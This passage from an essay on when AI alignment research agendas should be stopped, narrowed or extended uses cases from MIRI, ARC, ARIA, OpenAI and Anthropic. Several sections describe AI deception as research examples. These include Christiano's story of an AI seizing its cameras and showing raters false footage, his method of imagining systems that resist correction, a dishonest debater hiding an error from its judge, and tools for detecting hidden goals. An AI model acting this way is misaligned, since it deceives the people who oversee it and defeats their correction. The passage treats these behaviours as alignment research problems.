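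MIRI was optimistic, writing in the post that "none of us expect this research to die soon". It also announced that it would keep most results internal unless someone specifically decided to release them. MIRI worried that insights about alignment might also help people build more powerful AI, and found that its researchers thought more freely in private. It expected the policy to make its work harder for donors to judge.

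MIRI made yearly forecasts for its more public research. *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018) rates progress in each area from 1 (limited) to 5 (sizable), based mainly on the most important result of the year. Over 2015 to 2017, in the original five areas, 8 of the 15 forecasts matched the score that MIRI later gave itself. The largest misses were in work on how a system can trust a more capable successor, where MIRI twice predicted a 1 and awarded a 4. When MIRI merged the five areas into three, some errors in opposite directions cancelled out, and it warned readers that this made its record look better than it was. The same people made the forecasts and awarded the scores. The ratings also left out research that MIRI did not expect to publish soon, which probably excluded most of the 2017 project.

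In December 2019, MIRI described its progress as steady but its concrete results as disappointing. A year later, in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the work had largely failed, in the sense that neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. This was partly because they thought the research was moving too slowly to be ready before AI became as generally capable as people.

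Outsiders couldn't have applied this standard, since it depended on how hopeful two people felt about results that nobody else could see. It didn't fully settle the matter even inside MIRI, where many staff, including Soares, still had some hope for the underlying theory. A few kept trying to rescue the project, while others left or moved to new work.

MIRI still stopped when it could have afforded to continue. Donors had given it more than $6 million that year, and Soares and Yudkowsky were closing down a project that had grown partly out of their own ideas. Escalation of commitment would have made them more likely to continue. They made an honest decision and explained it afterwards, which a team can do without a kill criterion.

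MIRI might have learned more from the failure if it had written criteria in advance. Soares could not tell whether the cause was poor execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the theory. Separate milestones could have helped distinguish these. For example, if the team had proved the theorems it expected but could not turn them into working software, that would have been evidence against a flaw in the theory. MIRI could have set milestones without making its research public. In 2018 it could have published a cryptographic hash of its list of short-term feats, or shown the list to one trusted outsider, and in 2020 revealed how many it had achieved.

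### Proposals that one story can end

Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in 2021, has a method that finds failures much faster. In *My research methodology*, he describes alternating between thinking of a way to train an AI system and trying to think of a plausible story in which that training produces a system that deceives people and resists correction. He rejects or repairs the proposal if the story is consistent with everything he knows about the world, even if it is unlikely.

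In one simple proposal, an AI predicts what its cameras would show after each possible action, and people rate the predicted videos. In Christiano's failure story, the AI understands the world better than the raters do and finds a plan that gains control of the cameras by means they can't see, then shows them pleasing but false footage. He was far from certain that this would happen, but the story was enough to make him look for a better proposal.

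Failure stories can also have flaws. Christiano challenged a later proposal by imagining an AI that predicts the world by simulating it atom by atom, in terms too detailed for people to connect with anything they care about. He then noticed that the story was inconsistent, because the computer would have to simulate itself. He changed it so that the AI used coarser concepts that were still alien to people. The revised story held up, and he went back to improving the proposal.

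A counterexample can rule out a proposal without ending Christiano's agenda. He put the chance of finding a strategy with no plausible failure story at 25 to 50 per cent. If he couldn't find one, he hoped to combine the failure stories into a general account of why alignment might be impossible, which he calls a second kind of "victory condition". Either result would be valuable, but a researcher could also work for decades and reach neither. A kill criterion for this agenda would need to cover that case, for instance by cutting the work back if three years had produced neither a surviving proposal nor a general account of the obstacle.

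It would also need a judge, because people disagree about which stories are plausible. Christiano concedes that the problem is very imprecise. One reader asked how he knew when a story was compelling enough, and noted that people had raised similar objections to one of his earlier proposals years before he wrote up the decisive version. Another thought the same complaint applied to every proposal, since nobody can fully control what patterns of thought a system learns. If that counts as a failure story, no proposal can pass, and a rejection doesn't reveal a flaw specific to the proposal.

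### A baseline for theory

ARC later set itself a more measurable aim, which is to predict a network's average behaviour from its weights at least as accurately as random sampling does with the same amount of computing. According to its *Competing with sampling*, ARC previously had no particular benchmark for deciding whether its methods were good enough.

Sampling means running the network on random inputs and averaging the results. It works well for common behaviour but badly for rare disasters. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. The probability of all three is 10⁻¹⁸, so an investigator would need roughly 10¹⁸ samples to see it once. An investigator who knew from the network's structure that the conditions were independent could estimate each probability separately, with about three million samples in total, and multiply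 the three estimates.

ARC calls its conjecture the matching sampling principle. If sampling uses N random inputs, its squared error is on average the variance of the network's output divided by N. The principle claims that for any network there is a short explanation of its structure which lets an estimator do as well in about the same time:

(estimate − true average)² ≤ variance of the output / N

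ARC also requires the estimator to be "mechanistic", meaning that it derives its estimate from the network's structure instead of relying on the assumption that unseen inputs resemble the ones it has tried.

The first version of the principle could be satisfied trivially, because the explanation could contain the answer. ARC fixed this by having the estimator answer a randomly chosen question about the network, which an explanation of limited length can't anticipate. When someone finds an object that satisfies a definition's wording but misses its point, the definition survives, as this one did, if researchers can reword it to exclude that object without giving up what they wanted to say.

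ARC has not yet formally defined "mechanistic". The definition matters because random sampling already meets the requirements on time and average error. ARC's rule of thumb is that a mechanistic method avoids random sampling, though ARC warns that this isn't entirely correct. In a June 2026 post, Michael Winer of ARC gives a counterexample. Suppose we score each whole number up to 2³⁰ (about a billion) as +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and want the average score. We check 1,000 numbers at random and they all happen to score +1. A sampler would divide the total by 1,000 and estimate an average of 1. A mechanistic estimator would assume that the unchecked numbers cancel out, divide the total by 2³⁰ and estimate about one in a million. Both use the same random sample but make different assumptions about the remaining numbers.

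For a kill criterion to work, an outsider must be able to tell which methods qualify, even if ARC's researchers agree among themselves. To test this, ARC could list 20 estimation methods, have its researchers classify them independently, and check whether an outsider given only the definition classifies them the same way.

The new aim soon produced a result. In May 2026, ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* described a method that beats sampling on simple, untrained networks with random weights. In theory, its advantage grows in proportion to the number of neurons in each layer. With four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the method beat sampling at compute budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, and in some cases it matched sampling's accuracy with less than a hundredth of the computation. The general approach dates from 2022, but ARC believes it found the crucial details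 only because it had set out to beat sampling. We can't know what it would have found otherwise, but the account fits the case for milestones, since trying to beat a demanding baseline showed the researchers which errors they had to remove.

ARC compares explaining random networks to the first step of a proof by induction. The next step is to update the explanation throughout training, which ARC expects to be much harder. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), the paper behind ARC's post, lists several smaller problems that could serve as milestones, such as matching sampling on very deep or narrow networks. Solving the first step is modest evidence for the agenda, because someone who thinks trained networks are hopelessly complicated could also have expected it.

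ARC and the competition site AIcrowd also launched a public contest with at least $100,000 in prizes for estimating the average output of random networks. ARC allowed any method, including sampling, but strongly expected the best ones to avoid sampling entirely. The contest is useful while "mechanistic" lacks a definition, because anyone can compare scores before settling whether the winning method was mechanistic.

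The first main phase used 32 hidden layers, which ARC knew its own methods handled poorly. *A technique census of Phase 1*, a contestant's AI-assisted survey, found that sampling-based methods led among the entries whose authors had explained them. The advantage of ARC's reference method fell from a factor of 46 with four layers to 1.3 with 32. But the highest-ranked entrants published nothing, so the survey can't show whether ARC's expectation was wrong.

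AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* announced the second phase, with a closing date of 17 October 2026. This phase used networks four times as wide and half as deep as those in the first. ARC had warned contestants that it might change the dimensions, but the change probably favoured its own methods, which do best on wide, shallow networks. This is harmless in a contest, but a team using such a test as a kill criterion would have to fix the dimensions before anyone saw how the methods did.

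A member of ARC's team came close to stating a kill criterion in the discussion of the contest. He thought that good algorithms for random networks probably exist, but wrote that if they don't, ARC wants to learn that sooner "and give up on the project". Winer thinks that continued failure to understand even toy examples of trained structure would be "a huge red flag". Both statements describe a failure, but only the first includes a consequence, and neither has a date. ARC has good reason to add one now. In *Returning to ARC*, its returning leader calls the agenda an ambitious bet and expects the organisation to grow rapidly, and a larger organisation would waste more by continuing for too long.

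### From 10 parameters to 432

In January 2026, ARC's *AlgZoo* presented a collection of trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, compared with billions in large language models. ARC argues that anyone who hopes to understand large language models completely should first be able to understand these small networks, and at present nobody fully understands any but the very smallest.

The simplest example in the post has 10 parameters. It reads two numbers and has to indicate which is the second largest, which with two numbers means the smaller. It is wrong about once in 13,000 tries, and ARC can explain that figure without running the network. The network calculates a score of the form

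a₀x₀ − a₁x₁

and picks one number if the score is positive and the other if it is negative. The values of a₀ and a₁ depend on which of six regions the pair of numbers falls in. In four of the regions the network always picks correctly. In the other two, a₀ and a₁ should be equal but differ by about one part in 2¹¹, or 2,048. The network therefore goes wrong only when the two numbers are almost the same, and a little geometry gives an error rate of about 1 / (2π × 2,048), or one in 13,000. Sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs to get this close.

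ARC also tests its understanding of a network more strictly by counting the surprises left in the explanation. It checked 14 yes-or-no facts about the parameters and 4 about the regions, and counted one bit of surprise for each. The two near-equalities add about 22 bits, because two numbers would rarely agree so closely by chance. The total of about 40 bits is plausibly how much selection happened in training to arrive at this network from all the possible ones, so ARC thinks it has a full explanation. A much higher total would have meant that something was still unexplained.

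ARC studied a 32-parameter network that handles three numbers and is right 98.5 per cent of the time. It estimated the network's accuracy roughly as well as sampling does, and thinks it more or less understands the network. The next network it studied closely has 432 parameters, handles ten numbers and is right 95.3 per cent of the time. ARC worked out what 5 of its 16 neurons do and used the idea to build a better network by hand, but couldn't use it to estimate the original's accuracy well, and has challenged others to do so.

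The challenge shows why it helps to name the measure first. Two readers soon made real progress, one by finding a simple formula that fitted the activity of four neurons well, and the other by describing how the network keeps track of positions. Without a measure, either might have counted as an explanation. ARC's researchers asked the second reader to turn the account into an estimate of accuracy, deducing the patterns from the weights instead of observing them. In *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, a talk about the same models at the end of August, Hilton (2026) still described the target as surprisingly difficult.

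ARC supplied a claim, a measure, a baseline and a threshold, but no date or consequence. A team that took up the challenge could add them:

> We claim that people can predict how accurate a small trained network is by reasoning from its weights. By 31 December 2027 we will submit a method for the 432-parameter model. A colleague outside the team will then make 200 copies of the model, each with random noise added to its weights. Our mean squared error over the copies must be no higher than that of random sampling at each of three computing budgets that we name today. The same colleague will decide whether our method is really a form of sampling, and she has already ruled on the eight examples we attach. If we fail, we will publish what we tried, and all but one of us will move to other projects by March.

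### Plans with and without a date

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, published *The Plan* in December 2021 and has written yearly updates since. The original plan was to resolve the basic confusions about what an agent is, then build an AI that learns human values and acts on them. He thought this had a better than even chance of working in time, and his median estimate was that advanced AI was 10 to 15 years away. These forecasts cover the whole plan, so no single year's results could contradict them.

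In the 2022 update, Wentworth kept the first step but no longer committed to the second. He wanted to choose what to aim an AI at after researchers had learned to read the concepts inside one. This may well have been an improvement, and readers can see the change because he published both versions. But if the second step can be replaced, the plan needs another way to fail. One option is to test the hypothesis behind much of his work, that very different minds tend to arrive at the same concepts. In 2023 he and David Lorell published theorems giving conditions under which two models of the same data must share a concept. Such a theorem is a milestone for the theory, but it doesn't show that real networks meet the conditions, even roughly. A dated prediction that they do could turn out to be wrong.

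Developmental interpretability studies how structure forms in a network during training. Its launch post, *Towards Developmental Interpretability* (Hoogland and colleagues, 2023), proposed that important structure appears in distinct stages, and that mathematical tools from singular learning theory could detect them. The researchers planned to spend the first six months on sanity checks, collecting examples of such stages and testing whether the tools worked on them. By the end of that period, they expected to have a clear idea of whether the agenda was worth pursuing.

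This sets a subject and a time limit but no pass mark. The results were encouraging. In February 2024, about a month after the six months ended, *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning* reported distinct stages in small language models and in networks trained on a simple statistical task. Some of the stages were hard to see in the usual measure of training progress. But several of the same people had already launched a research organisation, Timaeus, in October 2023, when the sanity checks were half over, so stopping at the deadline would have meant redirecting an organisation as well as abandoning an idea. The good results may have justified the early start, but a team that wants an honest check should try to schedule it before hiring.

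### Debate after a counterexample

Some counterexamples that seem to end an agenda turn out to have a partial answer. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed training AI systems through debate. Two systems defend opposite answers to a question too hard for the human judge. One backs its answer with several smaller claims, the other picks one of these to dispute, and they repeat this until they reach a claim small enough for the judge to check. The hope is that a false answer must rest on some false claim, and that an honest opponent can lead the judge to it.

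In December 2020 Beth Barnes and Christiano described the obfuscated-arguments problem, in which a dishonest debater makes an argument containing an error that neither side can locate. Suppose a large number is the product of two secret primes, and the dishonest debater claims that it is prime. The debater divides the possible factors into 1,000 ranges and claims that each range contains no factor. Exactly one of these claims is false. The honest debater can run a quick test that shows the number isn't prime, but finding the factor could take longer than the age of the universe. If it has to dispute one range, it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking the false claim. A judge who knows about the quick test could settle this case, but harder questions may have no such test. The judge also can't reject every long argument, because honest debaters need them too.

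By 2021, Christiano's methodology post grouped debate with other proposals that shared a different failure story, in which the AI knows facts that its human judges can't reach. A lab with a rule to stop when a dishonest strategy beats the honest one would have abandoned debate around then.

In 2025 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras published *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, which changes the second debater's task. The prover still breaks its answer into smaller claims, but the second debater, called the estimator, now only has to give a probability for each. The prover then has to show that one of the probabilities is wrong. In the example, the estimator can give every range a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a factor. These chances add up to certainty that a factor exists, so the prover's main claim fails. The prover can't show that any single estimate is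 too high or too low, because it doesn't know where the factor is either. An honest estimator no longer has to find the error, and it needs about as much computing power as its opponent.

The answer is only partial because it requires honest arguments to be stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims must not overturn the conclusion. Suppose the number is prime, and an honest prover argues for this using the same 1,000 ranges. If the estimator lowers the probability that each range contains no factor by a tenth of a percentage point, which is too little for the prover to contest, the reductions can add up to 100 percentage points, enough to suggest that the prover missed a factor. The prover then needs a more stable argument, and nobody knows whether every important truth has one.

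The partial answer came about four and a half years after the counterexample, longer than most teams would wait. Stopping in 2020 would have been a false stop only if debate eventually works, which nobody has shown. But the case suggests that a kill criterion should distinguish counterexamples that defeat a particular protocol from those that would defeat any version of the idea. Barnes and Christiano's counterexample was of the first kind. A team could respond by writing down which features of the protocol the counterexample depends on, allowing a fixed period to change them, and cutting back to one or two people if nobody succeeds.

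### When proofs take days

In 2026, AI systems proved several famous open conjectures, some within days. Old deadlines for milestones stated as theorems are therefore far too long. These proofs also change how much evidence a failed attempt provides.

Suppose a team thinks there is an even chance that known methods can settle its conjecture one way or the other. If they can, a year of human work has a 60 per cent chance of doing it. After a year without an answer, the chance that the conjecture is within reach falls to

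(0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5) ≈ 29 per cent.

Now suppose an AI system would settle such a conjecture 80 per cent of the time within a week. A week without an answer lowers the chance to

(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5) ≈ 17 per cent.

The team now learns more from a week of failed attempts than it used to learn from a year of them. It should therefore try the AI system on each conjecture first, and set a long deadline only for those the system neither proves nor refutes. Failure suggests that a conjecture is hard, but not that it is false, since the system may fail on a true conjecture as easily as on a false one.

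Faster proofs also make it easier to collect theorems that don't matter. When a proof took a year, a team had good reason to choose its conjecture carefully. A team that can prove 50 statements in a month will find some that sound like progress, much as the six researchers could find a favourable comparison among ten. Before asking an AI system to prove anything, the team should name the theorem that would change its plans and state the theorem's assumptions. A proof-checking program can confirm that the proof is valid, but somebody still has to check that the formal statement means what the team intended.

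AI systems help less when researchers don't yet have a precise statement to prove. ARC hopes to detect when a model does well on a particular input for the wrong reasons, which would help to catch deception, but Winer reports that nobody has managed to turn this hope into a well-defined conjecture. MIRI was in a similar position in 2018, when it described precisely naming the problem as half the battle. A deadline for work like this should still allow for months of human thought, and a fixed period of work may suit it better than a required result.

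AI systems can speed up attacks on a proposed definition. ARC could ask them for an estimator that meets its definition of "mechanistic" but is obviously sampling, or for one that its researchers consider mechanistic but the definition excludes. People would still have to recognise that each example exposes a flaw in the definition. If an AI system finds a new counterexample every day and the team keeps patching the definition, the number of patches is no sign of progress, and Lakatos would have called the programme degenerating. A better milestone is a definition that survives four weeks of attack and also lets someone prove a theorem that they couldn't have stated before.

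## Stopping, narrowing or extending when the deadline arrives

The hidden-goals team gets its result on 31 January 2028. If the tool has failed, the written criterion determines most of what the team does next. Most teams will have looser rules and will still have to choose whether to stop, keep a small effort going, change the method but keep the goal, or extend the deadline once. Any of these can be the right decision, but a team can also use any of them to avoid the result.

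| Choice | Evidence that justifies it | Sign of an evasion |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | A fair test gave a clear failure, or the work is no longer needed | Leaders end the work shortly before a result is due, and nobody publishes what it found |
| Keep a small effort | Progress depends on something outside the team that may change, such as a new kind of model | The people who stay have no question of their own and are soon hiring again |
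| Change the method, keep the goal | An independent check shows which part failed, and the new method doesn't rely on it | The team rewords the goal to suit what the new method can do |
| Extend once | The team can name what is missing, and a pass would be enough to justify continuing | The team could have given the same reason at any earlier date |

Stopping can be abused. A lab that wants researchers for a product can close a project a month before its test, and then nobody learns whether the idea worked. If a team has already put in most of the money and work a test needs, it is usually worth finishing the test before stopping. Narrowing and extending are easier to abuse because they let people carry on as before. A team can check itself by listing what each person will do next month that they weren't doing last month. If the list is empty, the team is carrying on as before, whatever it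 calls the decision.

### When the result is close

Suppose the tool finds 11 of the 20 goals, one short of the pass mark. Its supporters will say it nearly passed, and its critics will say that a fail is a fail. The team can use its earlier estimates to work out how much the missing goal matters. It thought that a working tool would find at least 8 goals 95 per cent of the time and at least 12 goals 80 per cent of the time, so a working tool should score between 8 and 11 in 15 per cent of tests. The same subtraction gives the other rows. (For simplicity, this leaves out the later conditions on false alarms and the baseline.)

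| Goals found | How often, if the agenda works | How often, if it doesn't | Chance that it works after this score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 7 | 5% | 40% | 3% |
| 8 to 11 | 15% | 30% | 11% |
| 12 to 15 | 30% | 20% | 27% |
| 16 to 20 | 50% | 10% | 56% |

The last column starts from the team's 20 per cent. For a near miss, the calculation is

(0.2 × 0.15) / (0.2 × 0.15 + 0.8 × 0.30) ≈ 11 per cent.

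The break-even probability is 12 per cent, so stopping is better after either kind of failure, but clearly better only after a low score. After a near miss, finishing the work would lose about 0.4 researcher-years on average, which is too small to matter much.

A second independent test would be worth up to 2.3 researcher-years at that point, because a pass would raise the chance of success to 25 per cent. After a score below 8, an ordinary pass on a second test would raise it only to about 8 per cent. A second score of 16 or more would raise it just above the break-even, but such a score is so unlikely that the test would be worth less than a tenth of a researcher-year. Before asking for more time, a team should work out whether the result it hopes for would be good enough to change the decision. Narrow passes are ambiguous too. After a score of 12 to 15, a second test would be worth about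 1.1 researcher-years, since a very low score would justify stopping, but a team that has just passed has little desire to run one.

The team could have written a second test into its criterion for any score from 8 to 11. This would reduce the share of working agendas it wrongly stops from 20 to 8 per cent, but raise the share of non-working agendas it wrongly continues from 30 to 39 per cent. On average, the change would save about 0.6 researcher-years, before subtracting the work of running the extra tests. The team gave up that gain by making a single result binding, so that nobody could reopen the decision. This seems a reasonable trade for people who know how much they will want to reopen it. Retesting repeatedly is much worse than one planned retest, because a useless tool will eventually pass by luck.

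A result can also be mixed. Suppose the tool finds 14 goals but also reports a hidden goal in 4 of the 10 ordinary models. The team may be able to fix that by making the tool more cautious, and could use one extension to test whether it still finds as many goals in a fresh set of models. Now suppose the tool finds 14 goals with no false alarms, and the baseline tools find 13. The tool works, but investigators hardly need it, and more months of work won't help unless it improves faster than the baseline does. The team has more reason to stop in this second case than in the first, even though the score is better.

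### An extension on the record

Anthropic's public safety roadmap gives the dates and reasons for one extension, though for a security project rather than an alignment agenda. The company wanted to know how its main work would change under extreme security, for instance on isolated networks. It planned to finish a list of the components it would need, with rough costs and timelines, by 15 May 2026. On 5 May Anthropic moved the date to 30 September, explaining that it wanted the same resources for a broader effort to improve security. In the same note it said early discussions had left it sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years.

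That scepticism was a reason to stop, but Anthropic extended the deadline, partly to get a better-grounded view. In October it reported that it had built prototypes, made the list, and planned to run some of its systems in isolated environments in the near future. Although the isolated environments were still only planned, the extension seems to have prevented a false stop. Anthropic kept the deliverable the same and extended only once. It admitted that it had not focused on physical security controls, which were part of the original project, "in favor of other work".

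Anthropic (2026) says in its roadmap that it will try not to make goals less ambitious merely because it can't carry them out, but outsiders can't easily tell whether a company is unable to do something or prefers to do something else. Anthropic made this easier to check by naming the goal that would get the resources, which has its own date of 1 July 2027. A research team that extends its deadline because of other priorities could also name the work it is putting first, and outsiders could then check whether that work happened.

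An extension should also include a date for deciding what comes next. Without one, a team can finish the extra work on time and then spend months discussing it. On 29 March 2026, Anthropic finished an internal report on how long it keeps customers' data and promised to set a new goal within six weeks or announce that it wouldn't. On 5 May it announced that it would not set one, and gave its reasons.

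### ARIA cancels a competition

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) changed a much larger plan. Its Safeguarded AI programme began in mid-2024 with a budget of £59 million and aimed to show that advanced AI can do useful work in critical settings under mathematical guarantees of safety. The original plan had three parts: mathematical tools, machine learning, and applications such as energy networks and clinical trials. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page describes a planned decision point in the machine-learning part. Up to five teams would spend three and a half months writing full proposals, and then one non-profit would receive £18 million to do the research.

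ARIA never made that award. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), programme director David Dalrymple said the last four or five leading AI models had all been more capable than he expected. He now thought AI companies would soon develop many of the abilities he had planned to fund. Shortly before applications closed, he told two colleagues that he would probably select nobody. ARIA's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple agreed quickly, and so did the chief executive. Dalrymple admitted it hadn't occurred to him that ARIA could abandon the selection so late.

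This account comes from the agency's own publicity, but it isn't especially flattering to the director. He planned to finish the competition even though he already believed it would probably produce no winner. The planned decision point was for comparing applicants, and only someone who wasn't running the programme asked whether to hold the competition at all. Cooper saw the same weakness in NASA's phase reviews.

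No team had missed a milestone, since none had started the main research. ARIA stopped because it expected other people to do the work anyway, and a kill criterion can cover that case. Dalrymple had expectations about how capable models would be by each date, so he could have written them down in 2024, along with the capability level at which the £18 million would stop being useful. ARIA cites no such threshold in explaining its decision.

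It is less clear whether ARIA kept its goal. In November 2025 it said its conviction in the programme's vision was unchanged and presented the pivot as a different path. By May 2026 the programme had a new director and a new statement of its aims, *Safeguarded AI*. In it, Ammann repeats the point about faster progress, explains that the £18 million went to the mathematical tools, and adds a second reason. The original programme was also meant to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that can verify its safety. Timely international agreement on this now looks less likely, so the programme aims instead to make society more resilient, starting with secure software.

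So ARIA changed part of its theory of change as well as its method. Both changes may be right. But someone who doubted in 2024 that governments would agree on gatekeepers has been right about the programme so far, and could learn this only because Ammann gave the second reason. When a team says it has changed its method and kept its goal, readers can test the claim by comparing the old and new theories of change step by step.

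The new plan has more frequent checks than the old one. In its latest call for cybersecurity teams, ARIA asks them to work in eight-week cycles while a separate team attacks each system they verify. ARIA reviews applications every quarter and may fund nobody. The programme ends in late 2027, and Ammann lists another call for applications that year as an open question. She also expects to regularly revise what counts as an ambitious result. That is sensible when AI is improving so fast, but it would also let the programme describe whatever it achieves as ambitious. The programme could avoid this by setting the standard for each cycle before the cycle begins and revising only the standards for later cycles.

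### Endings that tell us little about the research

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligent AI within four years. The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a human one, and OpenAI promised it 20 per cent of the computing power the company had already secured. To count as a success, a solution had to convince the machine-learning and safety communities. The goal therefore had a deadline and a rough indication of who would judge the result, but no threshold for success and no consequence for missing the deadline.

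In May 2024, ten months into the planned 48, both leaders left and OpenAI dissolved the team, moving its remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. Fortune, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that the team never received its promised share. The research had not failed. In December 2023 the team had shown that when a model about as capable as GPT-2 supervised the training of GPT-4, GPT-4 performed much better than its supervisor. Other researchers kept working on this problem, including the automated researchers that Anthropic tested in 2026.

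A four-year kill criterion would have made no difference, because the team didn't last four years. A milestone for the company might have helped. For example, OpenAI could have promised a stated amount of computing power by the end of 2023, and the team could have agreed to say publicly if it didn't arrive. Outsiders would then have known within six months that the four-year plan wasn't getting a fair test. If an agenda depends on a promise from its funder, that promise should have a deadline too.

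Anthropic's interpretability team, by contrast, changed direction without closing. On 3 December 2026 Lindsey announced that over the past year the team had moved substantially away from trying to understand neural networks completely. It had moved towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards describing how models think at several levels of detail. The main reasons were the need to investigate and catch misbehaviour, and the growing amount of reasoning that models don't write down. On the second point, Lindsey cites OpenAI's finding that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

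These are reasons to think that imperfect tools have become more useful, not that the old agenda had failed. Lindsey explains the change at the start of the update without citing any earlier milestone that the team had met or missed, not even Amodei's public goal for 2027.

This leaves other researchers without information they need. Suppose a doctoral student is deciding whether to try to reverse-engineer a whole network. If Anthropic moved because the work was going badly, she should probably choose something else. But if it moved because a company with misbehaving models has more urgent problems, the work may be as promising as before and fewer people are doing it, so she has more reason to start. A team that changes direction could help her by saying how likely it now thinks the old agenda was to work. Lindsey's new time frame also suggests holding the next review in June 2028, eighteen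 months after the announcement. Somebody could then list which of the new projects had changed how Anthropic trains or monitors a model.

### Managers who can stop other people's projects

Some research funders don't leave these decisions to the teams. ARPA-E, a US agency modelled on DARPA, funds high-risk energy research. Most public funders interfere very little after making a grant, but Goldstein and Kearney (2020), in *Know when to fold 'em*, explain that ARPA-E's staff can abandon a project, or shrink or expand its budget or timeline. They treat these powers as real options, a term from finance for the right, but not the obligation, to do something later. A funder that can stop paying risks less money when it starts an uncertain project. The hidden-goals team used the same reasoning when it decided to hire nobody before its 12-month test.

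According to Physics Today's *ARPA–E can't reach the promised land alone*, a manager can quickly end a project that fails to progress, and ARPA-E's projects are expected to fail more often than the Energy Department's applied research. The article also quotes Goldstein's warning against assuming that risky projects do worse overall. Goldstein and Kearney call their study an empirical description. A description of which projects managers cut can't show whether they cut the right ones, because that would require knowing what the cancelled projects would have achieved. An agency could learn a little by following the researchers who found money elsewhere, though their projects would tend to be the most promising.

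A manager may act on a missed milestone when a team wouldn't. If the project stops, the team loses it and perhaps some jobs, while the manager gets back a budget and usually has another specific proposal that needs the money. Stopping projects is also an ordinary part of a manager's work, and ARIA's chief technology officer could suggest stopping in one sentence. In a team, somebody has to raise the subject with colleagues who would rather not discuss it.

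Still, managers under this model are less detached than they seem. Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues describe programme directors who design the programmes, choose the projects and manage them. These directors know the subject well, but they also made the original choice, like the students in Staw's experiment. New decision makers did better in Boulding and colleagues' study, so an agency could have the director run the projects and a colleague from another programme decide what to do about missed milestones.

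That colleague would know less, and the cost can be large. Out of 100 agendas like the hidden-goals tool, 60 fail the 12-month test and only 4 of those work. Suppose the people who built the tool can see a sign that the score doesn't show, such as a faint trace of the right goal in most of the models it got wrong. The sign appears in 3 of the 4 failed tools that work and in 8 of the 56 that don't. When a team honestly reports the sign, the chance that its agenda works is 3 in 11, or 27 per cent, well above the break-even. Continuing those 11 agendas would be worth

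3 × 50 − 11 × 6 = 84 researcher-years.

A manager who sees only the scores stops all 60 and loses this.

The manager could ask each team whether it saw the sign, but people who hope to find faint traces easily see them. If teams report the sign in more than 22 of the 56 hopeless cases, a reported sign has less than a 12 per cent chance of belonging to a working tool (3 / (3 + 22) = 12 per cent), and the manager does better to ignore the reports. The reports are therefore useful only if the teams aren't too optimistic, which a manager can't easily tell. It helps to define the sign before the test and have somebody else look for it. The hidden-goals team, for example, could have asked its blind judge to mark each wrong answer as related or unrelated to the true goal.

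Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues think the ARPA model suits mission-oriented research on technologies near the start of their S-curve, the typical path of slow early improvement, then rapid gains, then a plateau. Much of alignment research fits that description. Slow progress is hardest to interpret at this early stage, because a promising technology and a hopeless one can look alike. A manager therefore needs to understand why a milestone was missed and can't rely on the score alone.

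### What drove each decision

| Case | What existed beforehand | What drove the decision |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's 2017 research, largely given up in 2020 | A general aim and private expectations | Its leaders' loss of hope |
| OpenAI's Superalignment team, dissolved in 2024 | A four-year goal | Events inside the company, not the research results |
| Google DeepMind's work on sparse autoencoders, cut back in 2025 | A claim, a measure and a baseline | Disappointing results, weighed afterwards |
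| ARIA's machine-learning award, cancelled in 2025 | A planned choice between applicants | Faster AI progress than the director expected |
| Anthropic's interpretability research, redirected in 2026 | A company goal for 2027 | New safety needs |
| Anthropic's secure-environment project, extended in 2026 | A named deliverable and a date | Other priorities, announced ten days before the date |

No team in these cases stopped because it had met a complete kill criterion. The table can't show how common such stops are, because a group that quietly dropped an idea on the agreed date would have had little reason to tell anyone. The decisions were not necessarily bad. Several rested on information no milestone would have captured, and ARIA and MIRI gave up things they could have kept paying for.

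Deadlines seem to have had some effect even when missing them had no set consequence. Anthropic announced its extension just before the old deadline and its results 19 days after the new one. MIRI and the interpretability team had no such deadline for the research they left, and each described a change that had built up over a long period.

### Publishing the outcome

Another of Anthropic's roadmap goals shows that an honestly published outcome can still be hard to interpret. Its target date was 1 October 2026. Among other things, the company promised to thoroughly test its own arguments that its models are aligned, and to check a sample of its training data against Claude's constitution, its public statement of how the model should behave. Anthropic retired the goal on 19 October. It had met several parts but tested its arguments less extensively than intended. It had run the data check,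 found nothing that existing reviews weren't already catching, and stopped running it routinely.

Finding nothing is a good reason to drop a check only if the check would have detected a problem. Anthropic could have tested this by planting bad examples in the sample, but it doesn't mention doing so. The company deserves credit for putting the full text of the old goal next to the outcome, where anyone can see the shortfall. But it labels the goal "retired", which could describe a goal that was met, missed or dropped for lack of interest. The company chose no replacement, saying it wanted to think more about which goals work best for alignment.

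The label matters because reputation is the main penalty here. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports Anthropic's statement that falling short of its goals would "reflect poorly" on it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, complains that these are public goals and not commitments. A penalty of this kind works only if outsiders can see a miss without reading several pages of text. Four words would cover most cases: met, missed, withdrawn (the team stopped before the test) and void (the test itself was faulty). After the word comes the explanation. For the hidden-goals tool, it might read:

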